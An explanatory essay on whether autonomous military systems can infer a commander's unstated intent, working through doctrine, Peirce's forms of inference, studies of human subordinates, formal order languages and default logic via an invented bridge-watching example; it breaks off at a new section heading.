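# Can autonomous systems infer a commander's intent? Deduction, induction and abduction from situational awareness

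## What does it mean to infer a commander's intent from the situation?

Commander's intent is the purpose of a military operation and the end state the commander wants. Armies include it in orders so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits. The situation can change after an order is given, and the commander may by then be out of reach. If subordinates know the purpose as well as the task, they can look for another way to achieve it instead of stopping or continuing with a task that has become pointless.

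Autonomous systems, meaning machines that choose their actions without a person approving each one, run into the same difficulty. When its radio link fails or the enemy jams it, a robot cannot ask its commander and has only its orders, stored knowledge and sensor readings to go on. Whether such a machine could work out the purpose behind an order is partly a question about military practice and partly one about logic. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning, called abduction, which works back from an observation to whatever would explain it.

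### Commander's intent and mission command

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) takes its definition of commander's intent from American joint doctrine. The intent is a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired military end state, which is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. It should help subordinates achieve the commander's desired results without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. Commanders may describe the end state by relating the condition of their own force to that of the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population. They may also add key tasks, which the force as a whole must complete to reach the end state. Subordinates can use these to derive implied tasks, which the order does not name but which somebody must do for the named tasks to succeed.

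All of this has to fit into a brief paragraph. The Army wants soldiers two levels below the commander to remember it easily, and each commander's intent to fit within that of the commander two levels up. It also expects commanders to write the paragraph themselves and, where possible, deliver it face to face so that listeners can clear up any doubts immediately. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name, but that he had drafted only the intention himself.

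In mission command, the style of command that relies on intent, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), in force since June 2026, summarises this as "centralised intent and decentralised execution". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) has separate sections on mission command and commander's intent. British forces use NATO doctrine with national additions. In the UK edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Publication (AJP)-01(F)*, the doctrine from which the other two derive, those additions take precedence wherever terms differ.

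The German name for mission command is *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The reformers had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan is at all certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so a commander should issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to the people on the spot. The German army wrote the principle into its regulations in 1888. Some historians date its beginnings to reforms that started in 1858, and doubt that German officers practised it as consistently as its admirers suppose.

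Mission command gives subordinates considerable freedom. Its German form required leaders to adapt to the situation as they personally saw it, even where that meant going against earlier instructions. The U.S. Marine Corps similarly states, in a passage reprinted in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, that the purpose of intent is to let subordinates depart from the original plan when something unforeseen happens, in a way that still serves their superiors' aims. The U.S. Army expects initiative even in tightly controlled operations once the existing orders no longer make sense. As early as 1905, it told its officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive or when they could not foresee the circumstances. They were to stress the object and leave the means open.

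An exchange of letters from April 1864 shows how a good subordinate infers what an order leaves unstated. Ulysses S. Grant asked William T. Sherman to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, break it up and do all the damage he could to the enemy's war resources. He left Sherman to decide how. Sherman replied six days later with a plan of operations and a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against a third Union force under Nathaniel Banks. Grant had not asked for this promise in the passages that the U.S. Army reprints. He had written only that he meant all parts of the army to work together, and Sherman inferred what that required of him. Grant had also asked to see the plan early, so he could correct Sherman if Sherman had misread him.

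### An order without a purpose

Take away the safeguard and the stated purpose, and the problem looks like this. The example is invented.

A commander orders a team of robots to watch a bridge until 18:00. During the watch, the team loses radio contact with headquarters. It can still raise an alarm with signal flares, but it cannot use them to ask a question. The river has also fallen since the commander gave the order, and a ford 3 km north of the bridge that was too deep to use is now passable. The robots cannot see the ford from the bridge, and there are too few of them to watch both. Should they stay at the bridge?

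The commander gave no purpose. By the Army's standard that makes it a poor order, since the Army wants each task to come with a who, what, when, where and why, and puts particular emphasis on the why. Even commanders who do state a purpose leave part of it unsaid, though, as Grant did, and an order with no purpose at all shows the gap at its widest. At least three purposes fit this one:

- P1: the commander wants a warning if the enemy crosses the river.
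- P2: the commander wants to keep the bridge safe for the team's own column, which is going to use it.
- P3: the commander wants the enemy to see the team at the bridge, and so to expect a crossing there.

While the river was high, P1, P2 and P3 all required the same action from the robots, so nobody needed to tell them apart. Now that the ford is passable, the team should go there under P1, because an enemy who hopes to cross unnoticed will prefer an unwatched ford to a bridge with robots on it. Under P2 it should stay at the bridge, because the column needs the bridge whatever happens elsewhere on the river. Under P3 it should also stay, because the deception lasts only while the enemy can see the team in the expected place.

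Two of the three purposes favour staying, but that is a reason to stay only if all three are about equally likely and a mistake would be about equally serious under each. Nothing in the story so far supports either assumption.

### How far situational awareness goes

If the commander did not put the answer into the order, the obvious place to look for it is the situation. The standard account of what it means to grasp a situation comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex machines. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) she divided situational awareness into three levels. At the first, perception, a person picks up the relevant elements of the surroundings. At the second, comprehension, the person understands what those elements mean when taken together. The third is projection: anticipating what they will do in the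 near future. (AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own training and testing, which is a separate subject.)

Suppose the robots do well on all three. They perceive that the water has dropped, the road is empty and the radio is silent. They comprehend that vehicles could now cross the ford. They project that it will stay passable for the rest of the watch, and that an enemy force reaching the river in that time could cross there unseen.

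All of this may be correct, and equally so whether the commander had P1, P2 or P3 in mind. Three such teams could be at identical bridges, with the same sensors and forecasts, under commanders who differ only in what they want. One team should leave for the ford and the other two should stay, even though all three have the same picture of the river and the enemy. So a team cannot infer its commander's purpose from that picture alone, however complete it is.

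Endsley's account allows for this. She describes comprehension as understanding what things mean for one's goals. A pilot and a farmer looking at the same storm cloud understand it differently because one has a flight to finish and the other has a field to harvest. The goals are an input that shapes what counts as relevant, and the three levels do not produce them. NATO also separates the two subjects, placing commander's intent under the commander's vision and skills and situational awareness under the management of operations, although the arrangement of chapters is only weak evidence.

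The commander is part of the situation too, so the situation can contain evidence of the commander's purpose. If the robots had noticed their own side's engineers marking out the road to the bridge that morning, they would have grounds to think that a column was coming, and P2 would look more likely. There would be no point in asking the robots to infer anything if such evidence couldn't exist. But somebody still has to reason from the evidence to the purpose. Projection can't do this, because it predicts a later state of things from the present one, and the purpose is among the commander's reasons for giving the order.

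### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) sorted inferences into three kinds. His paper *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878) explains them with three statements about beans: a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). We can infer any one of these statements from the other two, and the one we infer determines the kind of inference.

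| Inference | Known | Inferred | Can it be false when the premises are true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. | No |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans from this bag are white. | Yes. There may be a black bean further down. |
| Abduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. | Yes. They may have come from somewhere else. |

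In 1878 Peirce still called abduction "hypothesis", and he illustrated it with an example. Someone enters a room and finds a handful of white beans on a table, along with several bags that hold different kinds of beans. After some searching, they find that one of the bags holds only white beans. They can then fairly guess that the handful came from that bag, though finding a second bag of white beans would badly weaken the guess.

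Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion, and only when its premises are true. A team of robots that has wrongly settled on P1 can validly deduce that it should leave the bridge, but it will be wrong to leave.

In 1903, in lectures at Harvard, Peirce gave abduction the form in which philosophers usually quote it. Slightly reworded, it goes:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
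3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The conclusion of an abduction is deliberately weak. It gives a reason to suspect something, which is enough to justify looking into it but falls well short of a reason to believe it. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* (Omar and AlAhmad, 2026) accordingly describes abduction as the process that generates possible explanations for unexpected observations. Choosing the best of those explanations is a further step, which philosophers now call inference to the best explanation. Peirce also changed his mind about induction. In the bean example it means generalising from a sample, but in his later work it means testing a hypothesis against observations.

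Here, C is the commander's order to watch the bridge. If the commander wanted warning of a crossing, that order would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect P1. But the order would also be a matter of course if the commander wanted to protect the bridge for a column, or wanted the enemy to see somebody there. Peirce's schema therefore gives reason to suspect all three purposes, but it does not rank them.

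The word "surprising" also causes some trouble, because an order to watch a bridge is routine and surprises nobody. The details need explaining, such as why the commander chose this bridge and why the watch lasts only until 18:00. A column due in the late afternoon would explain the hour, but so would a deception that will have served its purpose by evening, or another unit taking over the watch at 18:00. The robots would need to notice that the hour needs explaining before they could infer anything from it, and the schema doesn't help them do that.

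The robots can also use deduction and induction. Once they suppose a purpose, they can deduce how to act on it. For example, if the commander wants warning of any crossing, and a team at the bridge cannot see the ford, then that team cannot give warning of a crossing at the ford. Induction draws on earlier cases. If this commander has mostly set such watches to get early warning, the robots have some reason to expect the same purpose again, though this case could be an exception.

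The three kinds of inference also help explain why armies write the purpose down. If the commander had put P1 in the order, the robots could have deduced most of what they needed from it. Stating the intent spares subordinates most of the abduction, in which careful reasoning from true premises can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

### Reading one's own commander and reading the enemy

Soldiers have long practice in inferring a purpose from a situation, but the purpose is usually the enemy's. Intelligence analysts make such inferences professionally, and *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) puts abduction at the centre of their work. Niemoczynski disagrees with Richards Heuer, an influential theorist of the field, who treated analysis as a matter of how people's minds handle incomplete and ambiguous information. Niemoczynski argues that analysis is about producing knowledge,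 so studying mental processes and mistakes in thinking is not enough to improve it.

An analyst and a subordinate may use the same form of inference, but they have different kinds of evidence. A commander writes an order for the people who will carry it out and wants them to understand it, so they can assume it contains what the commander thought they would need. On that assumption, the robots can learn a little even from the order's missing purpose. Perhaps the commander thought it obvious, or feared that the enemy might capture a robot and read its orders. The robots can also check their guess, at the latest when the radio comes back.

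A subordinate reading an order from a commander who wants to be understood can usually accept an explanation that fits the order neatly. An analyst studying enemy movements has to treat a very neat fit with some suspicion. The enemy intends its movements as a message to the analyst only when it wants to mislead, and then it will have tried to make a false explanation fit the evidence better than the true one.

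P3 is difficult to infer because the team's own commander is disguising it. Enemy scouts watching the bridge have to work out why the team is there, much as the robots must, and the commander wants the scouts to conclude that a column is about to cross. P3 therefore succeeds if the scene at the bridge looks like P2. The robots will also see anything the commander arranges for the scouts to see, such as engineers marking out the road, and it will point both to P2.

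So the robots may be unable to distinguish P2 from P3 by observation, however good their sensors are. This does no harm if they only have to decide whether to leave for the ford, since they should stay under either purpose. The difference would matter if, say, thick fog came down over the river. The robots would still have a job to do if they were guarding the bridge for a column, but not if they had been placed there for the enemy to see.

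## What must a subordinate know beyond the order, and how often do people read it correctly?

Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how people make decisions under pressure, lists seven kinds of information that an intent statement can give a subordinate. The order to watch the bridge until 18:00 contains very little of that information.

| Klein's item | What it tells the subordinate | What the bridge order has |
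|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which larger aim the task serves | Nothing. P1 (warning), P2 (protecting the bridge) and P3 (deception) all fit. |
| Objective | What the result should look like | Nothing |
| Sequence | The steps of the plan | One step: watch the bridge |
| Rationale | Why the commander chose this plan | Nothing about why this bridge, or why until 18:00 |
| Key decisions | Choices that may come up on the way | Nothing about the ford |
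| Anti-goals | Outcomes to avoid | Nothing |
| Constraints | Limits and other considerations | The finishing time |

Some of these items can stand in for others. If the commander had added the anti-goal "nobody must cross the river unseen", the robots could have worked out that P1 was the likely purpose. An instruction to move to the ford if it became passable would have solved their problem without mentioning a purpose, but it would not have helped if fog had come down instead.

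The 97 real statements of intent that Klein collected ran from 21 to 484 words and often departed from the Army's guidance on content, according to *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. In *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), a collection of research papers, Keith Stewart notes that Klein found anti-goals in only five of 35 U.S. Army statements. Australian officers who rated eight features of a statement put anti-goals last. Yet anti-goals would distinguish the three purposes at the bridge rather well. Under P1 the outcome to avoid is an unseen crossing, under P2 it is losing the bridge, and under P3 it is the enemy realising that nobody means to cross there.

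Writing more does not always help. A contributor to Wavell Room (2021), a British website on military affairs, complained after staff exercises that modern intent paragraphs confuse junior commanders. That is one practitioner's opinion, but a 2007 experiment suggests part of the reason. As Holder describes it, Winner and colleagues compared statements that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that gave priorities for choosing among them, such as how to weigh risk and cost. People given the priorities agreed better about what the commander wanted and adapted better.

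### Explicit, implicit and common intent

Even a statement that covered all seven items would leave much unsaid. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, built a theory of command around this gap after a year of work with commanders from all three services. They define intent as an aim together with everything the aim connotes. Explicit intent is the part the commander states, either in the written order or in answer to a question. Implicit intent consists of the expectations, values and habits behind it, which the commander leaves unstated to save time and assumes subordinates understand.

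In their account, implicit intent has personal, military and cultural layers. Someone who has served under the bridge commander for years may know that the commander hates leaving any crossing unwatched. A soldier from the same army who has never met the commander will know what a team normally does when it loses contact. Neither should need to be told not to shoot at farmers walking across the bridge.

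Common intent consists of the explicit intent that a commander and subordinates share, plus any shared implicit intent that matters to the operation. Pigeau and McCann draw it as a pyramid with explicit intent as the small tip. A commander can convey the explicit intent in a few minutes, but people absorb the rest over years of training and working together, by watching how a commander reacts and hearing the reasons for decisions. According to *Short Bursts*, a Canadian article, the standard Canadian format for orders still had no intent paragraph in 1991, though by 2007 doctrine treated an explicit statement of intent as necessary. Without that statement, officers had to work out their commander's purpose from the rest of the order and from what they already knew.

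People who share less background need more explicit intent to reach the same understanding, which is why the theory's supporters worry about forces drawn from several countries or services. This matters a good deal for machines, because a robot shares less background with its commander than any foreign ally does.

The proportions of the pyramid are a guess. David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski, in Stouffer and Farley's collection, point out that nobody has shown that the layers differ in influence as the drawing implies, and that the layers overlap. They also found no established method of measuring common intent. The theory plausibly explains where shared intent comes from, but not how much of it subordinates have when they need it. Finding that out requires putting them in a situation that the order does not cover.

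### Sixteen company commanders

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, studied this with four active-duty U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from a brigade, the next level up, and worked with a staff to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander. Such briefings are normal practice and give the commander a chance to catch misunderstandings early.

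An investigator read all the orders and, for each battalion, wrote two situations that its plan had not anticipated. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company had done unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next. In both situations, the battalion commander's statement contained enough information to guide a response.

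The battalion commanders first said what they expected their company commanders to do in two situations. The company commanders then faced the same situations and reasoned aloud on video. Finally, the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched what they had expected.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two situations, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses (53%). Shattuck and Woods excluded six of those 17. In three, the company commander had stayed put, as the battalion commander wanted, but only after misreading the information. In the other three, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described, but he had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34%.

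The company commanders who matched started by working out where their own and the enemy's forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally did not mention the statement. One of them ordered a move that the company had no time to finish, and a few refused to act until they knew more. Others ignored reports about the enemy. Some stuck to their assigned task while a major event elsewhere on the battlefield put the battalion's aim at risk. If their commander had P1 in mind, robots that kept watching the bridge while the enemy crossed at the ford would make the same mistake.

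### What the 34% measures

Stewart, in Stouffer and Farley's collection, objects that the battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a response matched the one they expected, which is stricter than asking whether it fell within their intent. Different actions can serve the same purpose. For example, a commander with P1 in mind might expect the robots to go to the ford, but be just as satisfied to find them on a hill overlooking it. If the three responses "along the right lines" count as successes, the success rate rises to 14 out of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 rejected responses may also have been within intent.

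It was right, however, to leave out the three lucky matches. A robot that infers nothing and keeps watching the bridge will do what its commander wants under both P2 and P3, so scoring only its actions would credit it with an understanding it doesn't have.

The sample was also small. Even if all 32 responses had been independent, which they were not, 11 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 20% to 52%. No group worked without an intent statement, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the statements helped. Because the investigators chose moments when the plan had broken down, the result is weak evidence of how well subordinates understand orders on an ordinary day.

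Company commanders had served under their battalion commander for between a week and 21 months, and Holder notes that the length of time made no significant difference. This is some evidence against Pigeau and McCann, because if acquaintance builds shared intent, the longer-serving officers should have done better. But sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and time in the same unit is only a rough measure of how well one person knows how another thinks.

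Later studies mostly used different tests. In Multinational Experiment 3, which involved a headquarters spread over several countries, Andrew Leggatt asked more than 100 participants to mark statements about the commander's intent as true or false. Philip Farrell's analysis of the experiment put their accuracy at 70%. Tossing a coin would score 50% on such a test, and a person who knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70%, so the result can't be compared directly with the success rate in the American battalions, which was about half as high.

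Leggatt's more detailed results give some support to the idea that knowing the commander helps. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best, but only because they were better at rejecting false statements. All the teams were about equally good at recognising what the commander did want. One explanation, suggested by Stewart, is that commanders mostly write down what they want, so knowing what they don't want depends more on implicit intent. Anti-goals are rare in written statements, which fits this explanation. But those closest to the commander may have had more information, and the study did not separate this from the effect of knowing the commander.

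Subordinates can misread a commander's intent even when they are confident, agree with one another or have advanced software. Leggatt's participants in non-English-speaking countries scored lower than the rest, but were just as confident. In an Australian Army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy asked officers to rank possible reactions to events by how well they suited the commander's intent. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with one another but disagreed with their commander. In a joint experiment by the United States and Singapore, teams with more advanced command software identified the commander's intent less accurately than teams with basic tools.

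### What a robot would need

Holder asks what a robot would have to know, beyond the intent statement, to act on a soldier's intent. Other parts of a normal order give the enemy's position, the terrain, the timetable and the rules on using force. The robot also needs a map grid shared with the soldiers, up-to-date positions for everyone nearby, and a list of things that always matter, such as casualties and immediate threats. It must also know what a change in the situation implies for the plan, which the robots at the bridge cannot work out without a purpose.

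Holder sorts behaviour based on intent into seven types, roughly by how much the robot has to work out for itself. In the simplest types, it carries an object from one point to another, works out which parked car a soldier means, or interprets an instruction to go somewhere undetected. From the fourth type onwards, it has to choose tasks that serve a goal, and Holder considers only tests of these types to be real tests of intent. The fifth type is adapting when the situation changes, the sixth is taking direction from several people, and the seventh is working towards an end state without regular human input. The bridge order looks like an instruction of the first type, but once the radio fails and the ford opens, carrying it out requires the fifth and the seventh. Holder assumes that a robot doing either would know the desired end state.

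He expected the least from robots on implicit intent. Writing in 2017, he did not foresee them needing or using much of it in the near term, and proposed coding the essential parts as rules, such as always giving priority to helping casualties. He also warned that if soldiers have to spell out everything a robot lacks, preparing the robot may take more work than it saves.

That forecast predates today's language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can respond to written instructions. Doctrine and everyday moral norms are widely available in writing, so a machine can now learn much of the military and cultural layers by reading, although Holder had already asked how far reading doctrine can replace living within it. The personal layer is harder to learn because a commander's habits are unlikely to be in any training text. Somebody would have to record them or let the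 machine observe them.

### Comparing machines with real subordinates

Armies already rely on subordinates who sometimes misread their commander's intent, so a machine doesn't have to read it perfectly to be useful. The sensible comparison is with the officers who would otherwise do the job, given the same order and the same surprises. Comparing a machine's multiple-choice score with the 34% from the American battalions would favor the machine, because those company commanders had no list of answers to choose from.

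A fair test would also correct the faults in the original experiment. The commander should judge each response without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it, and should accept any response that serves the purpose. Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo proposed a suitable way to judge subordinates' orders, by asking whether they use the available forces to best serve the commander's intent. Stewart, in Stouffer and Farley's collection, describes this approach as still untested. The test should record reasons as well as actions, so that lucky matches don't count. But a machine's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice, so it would be safer to vary the situation and see whether the choice changes when it should.

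A machine that scored as well as the company commanders would still not be an equal substitute, because copies of the same software may all fail in the same way. The company commanders failed in different ways. Some acted on bad information, and others refused to act. If a commander posted a dozen robot teams along the river and the software wrongly favoured P1, they might all leave their bridges on the same afternoon.

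## What can a machine deduce from an order?

When people command other people, they often pass on little more than their intent, and the recipients use what they know of the situation to turn it into a plan. *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control* (Wood, Zaientz and colleagues, 2004) found this step very difficult to automate, so anyone directing a robot had to specify every detail. Part of the difficulty is language, because a machine can deduce something from an order only after a person or program has turned the order into statements that each have one meaning.

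### Putting an order into a formal language

Military engineers have been developing Battle Management Language (BML), an unambiguous language for orders and reports, since 2001. The U.S. Army wanted its command systems and simulations to share the same orders. A later version, Coalition BML, extended it to multinational forces and robots.

BML starts from five Ws: who is to do what, where, when and why. The commander's intent belongs under "why", but even the simpler items can be ambiguous. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) point out in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* that "where" can mean the location of the unit or of the action. A team told to watch a bridge might stand on it or observe it from a nearby field. The detail needed under "what" depends on the recipient. A unit that can plan for itself needs only the name of the task, as in *Auftragstaktik*, but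 a machine that cannot plan needs every step.

The 2007 conference paper *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* argues that systems that exchange orders through a shared data model cannot express a commander's goals well enough. It proposes a grammar based on Lexical Functional Grammar, a linguistic theory that describes a sentence by the roles its parts play, such as subject and object. A sentence is complete if it has every part its verb requires, and coherent if it has no part the verb doesn't allow. A program can check orders in the same way. If the grammar required a purpose, the program would flag the bridge order as incomplete, but it couldn't supply the purpose. Tolk and colleagues stress that BML only communicates decisions that people have already made.

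Newer tools let commanders write their intent in their own words. *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim et al., 2025) describes one that picks out the relevant information, shows it to the commander, and derives a score for comparing plans in a simulated battle. Platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood, but their impressions are only weak evidence of its accuracy. Showing the commander what it has found is a sensible precaution, because correct reasoning from a misinterpreted order can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

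### How the commander wants the task done

In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, Schneider (2020) found much research on what an operator intends to do but very little on how the operator wants it done. His framework, Operationalized Intent, describes the "how" with a hierarchy of quality goals, which ranks the qualities the operator wants in the work, and a list of execution constraints, which limits how the team may do it. The ranking can change with the situation.

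At the bridge, the quality goals might include staying hidden and saving battery power, and one constraint might be never to fire first. A machine could discard every option that breaks a constraint, then compare the rest by the highest-ranking goals. People could also inspect and correct the list of goals and constraints. Schneider contrasts this with older "associate systems", which estimated the intentions of pilots and other operators but kept their model of intent in a network that users could not inspect.

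Schneider tested the hierarchy with people operating simulated remotely piloted aircraft, in trials designed to shift their priorities partway through. An existing ranking algorithm estimated those priorities with an accuracy he judged acceptable by a rule of thumb. He concluded that estimating an operator's intent in real time is potentially feasible.

The robots could not deduce their commander's purpose even from a perfect ranking. If being seen ranked above staying hidden, the purpose could be P3 (deception), which requires the enemy to notice the team, or P2 (protecting the bridge), since a visible guard may discourage an attack.

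### What follows from the bridge order

Suppose somebody has formalised the order to watch the bridge until 18:00. The team must also stay within 5 km of the bridge and may fire only if someone fires at it. A machine can deduce several conclusions from these instructions and a few facts.

| Subject | Instruction | Added fact | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Watch the bridge. | The robots can watch only what they can see. | The team must stay within sight of the bridge. |
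| Time limit | Watch until 18:00. | It is not yet 18:00. | The watch must continue. |
| Boundary | Stay within 5 km of the bridge. | The ford is 3 km away. | Going to the ford would not cross the boundary. |
| Rules of engagement | Fire only if someone fires at the team. | Nobody has fired. | The team must not fire. |
| Implied task | Watch until 18:00. | The cameras need power. | The team must keep enough charge to run them until 18:00. |

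A machine needs written instructions for some things that soldiers would take for granted. Tolk and colleagues note that when one machine gives orders to another, even a prohibition, such as not crossing a line on the map, has to appear as a task. They suggest putting rules of engagement into a matrix that gives the right response for each combination of current task and event. Someone also has to decide whether the sender's or the recipient's rules apply.

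For times, they recommend a set of relations defined by the computer scientist James Allen, such as one event happening before or during another. George Mason University's research project *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* uses these relations with first-order logic, the standard formal logic for statements about all or some of a group of things. Given that the ford became passable during the watch and will remain so until 18:00, a machine could deduce that for the rest of the watch there will be a second crossing that the team cannot see.

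It can also answer the question the robots face, at least as far as the order itself goes:

1. Until 18:00, the team must watch the bridge.
2. The team cannot see the bridge from the ford.
3. It has too few robots to watch both.
4. So the team must not move to the ford before 18:00.

The order entails staying, but this deduction only establishes what the commander ordered when the river was high.

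### Why no purpose follows

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible case where its premises are true. One case where every premise is true and P1 (warning) is false therefore shows that P1 does not follow from the order. For example, a commander who wants to protect the bridge for a column could give the same order, with the same boundary and rules of engagement, beside the same river. The same test shows that P2 and P3 cannot be deduced either.

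The machine can't even deduce that the purpose is one of these three, because the commander might have had a fourth in mind. If somebody added the premise that it must be one of the three, the machine could reason by elimination. For example, given that no column was coming and that the commander did not want the enemy to see the team, it could deduce P1. The proof would then be only as reliable as the added premise.

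More facts about the river would not help either, unless the machine also had a premise connecting them to what the commander wants. One such premise could be that engineers mark out a road only when a column is going to use it, but this is false whenever a commander is staging a deception. Finding an unstated purpose therefore takes a different kind of reasoning.

### What a stated purpose adds

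Now suppose the commander had added "so that I get a warning if the enemy crosses the river". The machine has a new premise, and it can reason like this:

1. The commander wants a warning of any enemy crossing before 18:00.
2. The enemy can now cross at the ford.
3. The team cannot see the ford from the bridge, and nobody else is watching it.
4. So if the team stays, the enemy can cross without the commander getting a warning.

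Staying at the bridge no longer achieves the purpose, and the machine has deduced this from the purpose and the change in the river. The deduction also required the premise that nobody else was watching the ford, which may be hard to establish once the radio has failed.

The machine needs more premises to deduce whether the team should go to the ford, because from there the team would miss an enemy crossing at the bridge. One is a premise about the enemy, such as that a force hoping to cross unnoticed will choose the unwatched ford. This is reasonable, but the enemy may not behave that way. The machine also needs to know that the purpose takes priority over the task when the two conflict. Soldiers trained in mission command learn this, but a programmer would have to write it into the machine's program.

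If the commander had stated P2 or P3 instead, the same facts about the ford would give the machine no reason to move the team.

### Finding implied tasks

Planning staffs use much the same reasoning to work out what an order requires beyond the tasks it names. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system that would automate this work. The system would read the order, generate several courses of action (possible plans for carrying out the mission), test them in simulated battles and recommend the best one.

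The first stage, mission analysis, identifies the intent of the commanders one and two levels up and the specified tasks, which the order explicitly assigns. Both normally appear in the order, so a program can extract them from the text. Park and colleagues define implied tasks, which they also call inferred tasks, as additional tasks that the commander identifies by his or her own judgment. Yet they propose that a language model trained on such orders could extract these too.

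An implied task is by definition missing from the order, so a program has to work it out from the text and from facts about the world rather than extract it. Park and colleagues give the example of a unit that must secure an objective so that the forces behind it can manoeuvre. The implied task is to secure a route to the objective. If only one route exists and the unit cannot reach the objective without securing it, a machine can deduce that task. If there are two routes, it can deduce only that the unit must secure one of them. Choosing between them means weighing risks, which calls for the commander's judgment.

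The bridge order has implied tasks of both kinds. Saving enough battery power to last until 18:00 is necessary whatever the commander wants. Whether the team should hide from the enemy depends on the commander's purpose, and under P3 hiding would ruin the operation. A language model that had read thousands of orders might well suggest hiding, because teams on watch usually do. This problem does not arise in the example from Park and colleagues, because the order's purpose is known. They want the system to keep updating its analysis with battlefield information, and they warn that errors at this stage are likely to lead to flawed plans.

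### Exceptions nobody can list

The argument so far has assumed that the machine's premises are true without exception, but practical rules rarely are. The American computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper he illustrated it with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and however many conditions are listed, someone can always think of another.

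The robots face the same problem with a rule as simple as "a team at the bridge can give warning of a crossing there". The rule fails if there is fog, if the flares are damp, or if nobody at headquarters is looking in that direction. Military plans are full of conditions like these. Tolk and colleagues give the example of an attack that may begin only when supplies are sufficient. The amount of fuel needed depends on the terrain, the weather and the type of operation, and the amount of ammunition depends on the enemy and the soldiers' training.

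A machine that had to rule out every exception would hardly ever reach a conclusion, and one that ignored the exceptions would sometimes reach false conclusions. Early expert systems, which applied large sets of if-then rules written by specialists, had a related weakness. Wood and colleagues note that these systems coped badly with information that nobody had programmed them to handle.

People deal with this by assuming that things are normal and changing their minds when they learn otherwise. Classical logic doesn't allow that change of mind, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Suppose a machine has the rule that a team at the bridge can always give warning of a crossing there, and it then learns that fog has blinded the team. Its premises now contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction,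 so the machine could deduce any instruction for the team, including a harmful one.

### Default logic

The standard reply is default logic, which the Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980. It adds rules that hold unless something speaks against them. Each rule has a prerequisite, an assumption (Reiter called it a justification) and a conclusion. If the machine knows that the prerequisite is true, and nothing it knows or concludes contradicts the assumption, it may draw the conclusion. A rule for following orders might look like this:

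- **Prerequisite:** the commander has ordered a task.
- **Assumption:** the task still serves the commander's purpose.
- **Conclusion:** carry on with the task.

If the commander has stated P1 and the river is high, nothing contradicts the assumption, so the robots stay. Once they learn that the ford is passable and unwatched, they can deduce that staying no longer serves the purpose. The rule stops applying, and they withdraw the conclusion even though no one listed "unless a ford opens" as an exception.

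But defaults can conflict. Suppose the robots have one default to carry on with the last order after losing contact, and another to cover any crossing that nobody is watching. Once the ford opens, the first keeps them at the bridge and the second sends them to the ford. Either set of conclusions is reasonable under default logic, which provides no way to choose between them. Later versions let a programmer rank the defaults, but the programmer must know which should take priority, and at the bridge that depends on the purpose.

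The assumption is also hard to check. In first-order logic, no program can always determine whether a statement is consistent with the rest of the machine's knowledge base, so practical systems have to use simpler languages or accept an incomplete check. The machine detects an exception only if it can deduce from what is in the knowledge base that something is wrong. If the fact that damp flares may not light is missing, the machine will still assume after a soaking that it can raise the alarm.

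The commander did not actually state a purpose in the bridge order, so the robots cannot deduce that staying no longer serves one. Under the rule for following orders, they would stay at the bridge even if the commander wanted a warning and the enemy was already crossing at the ford.

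## What can a machine learn from a commander's past orders and choices?

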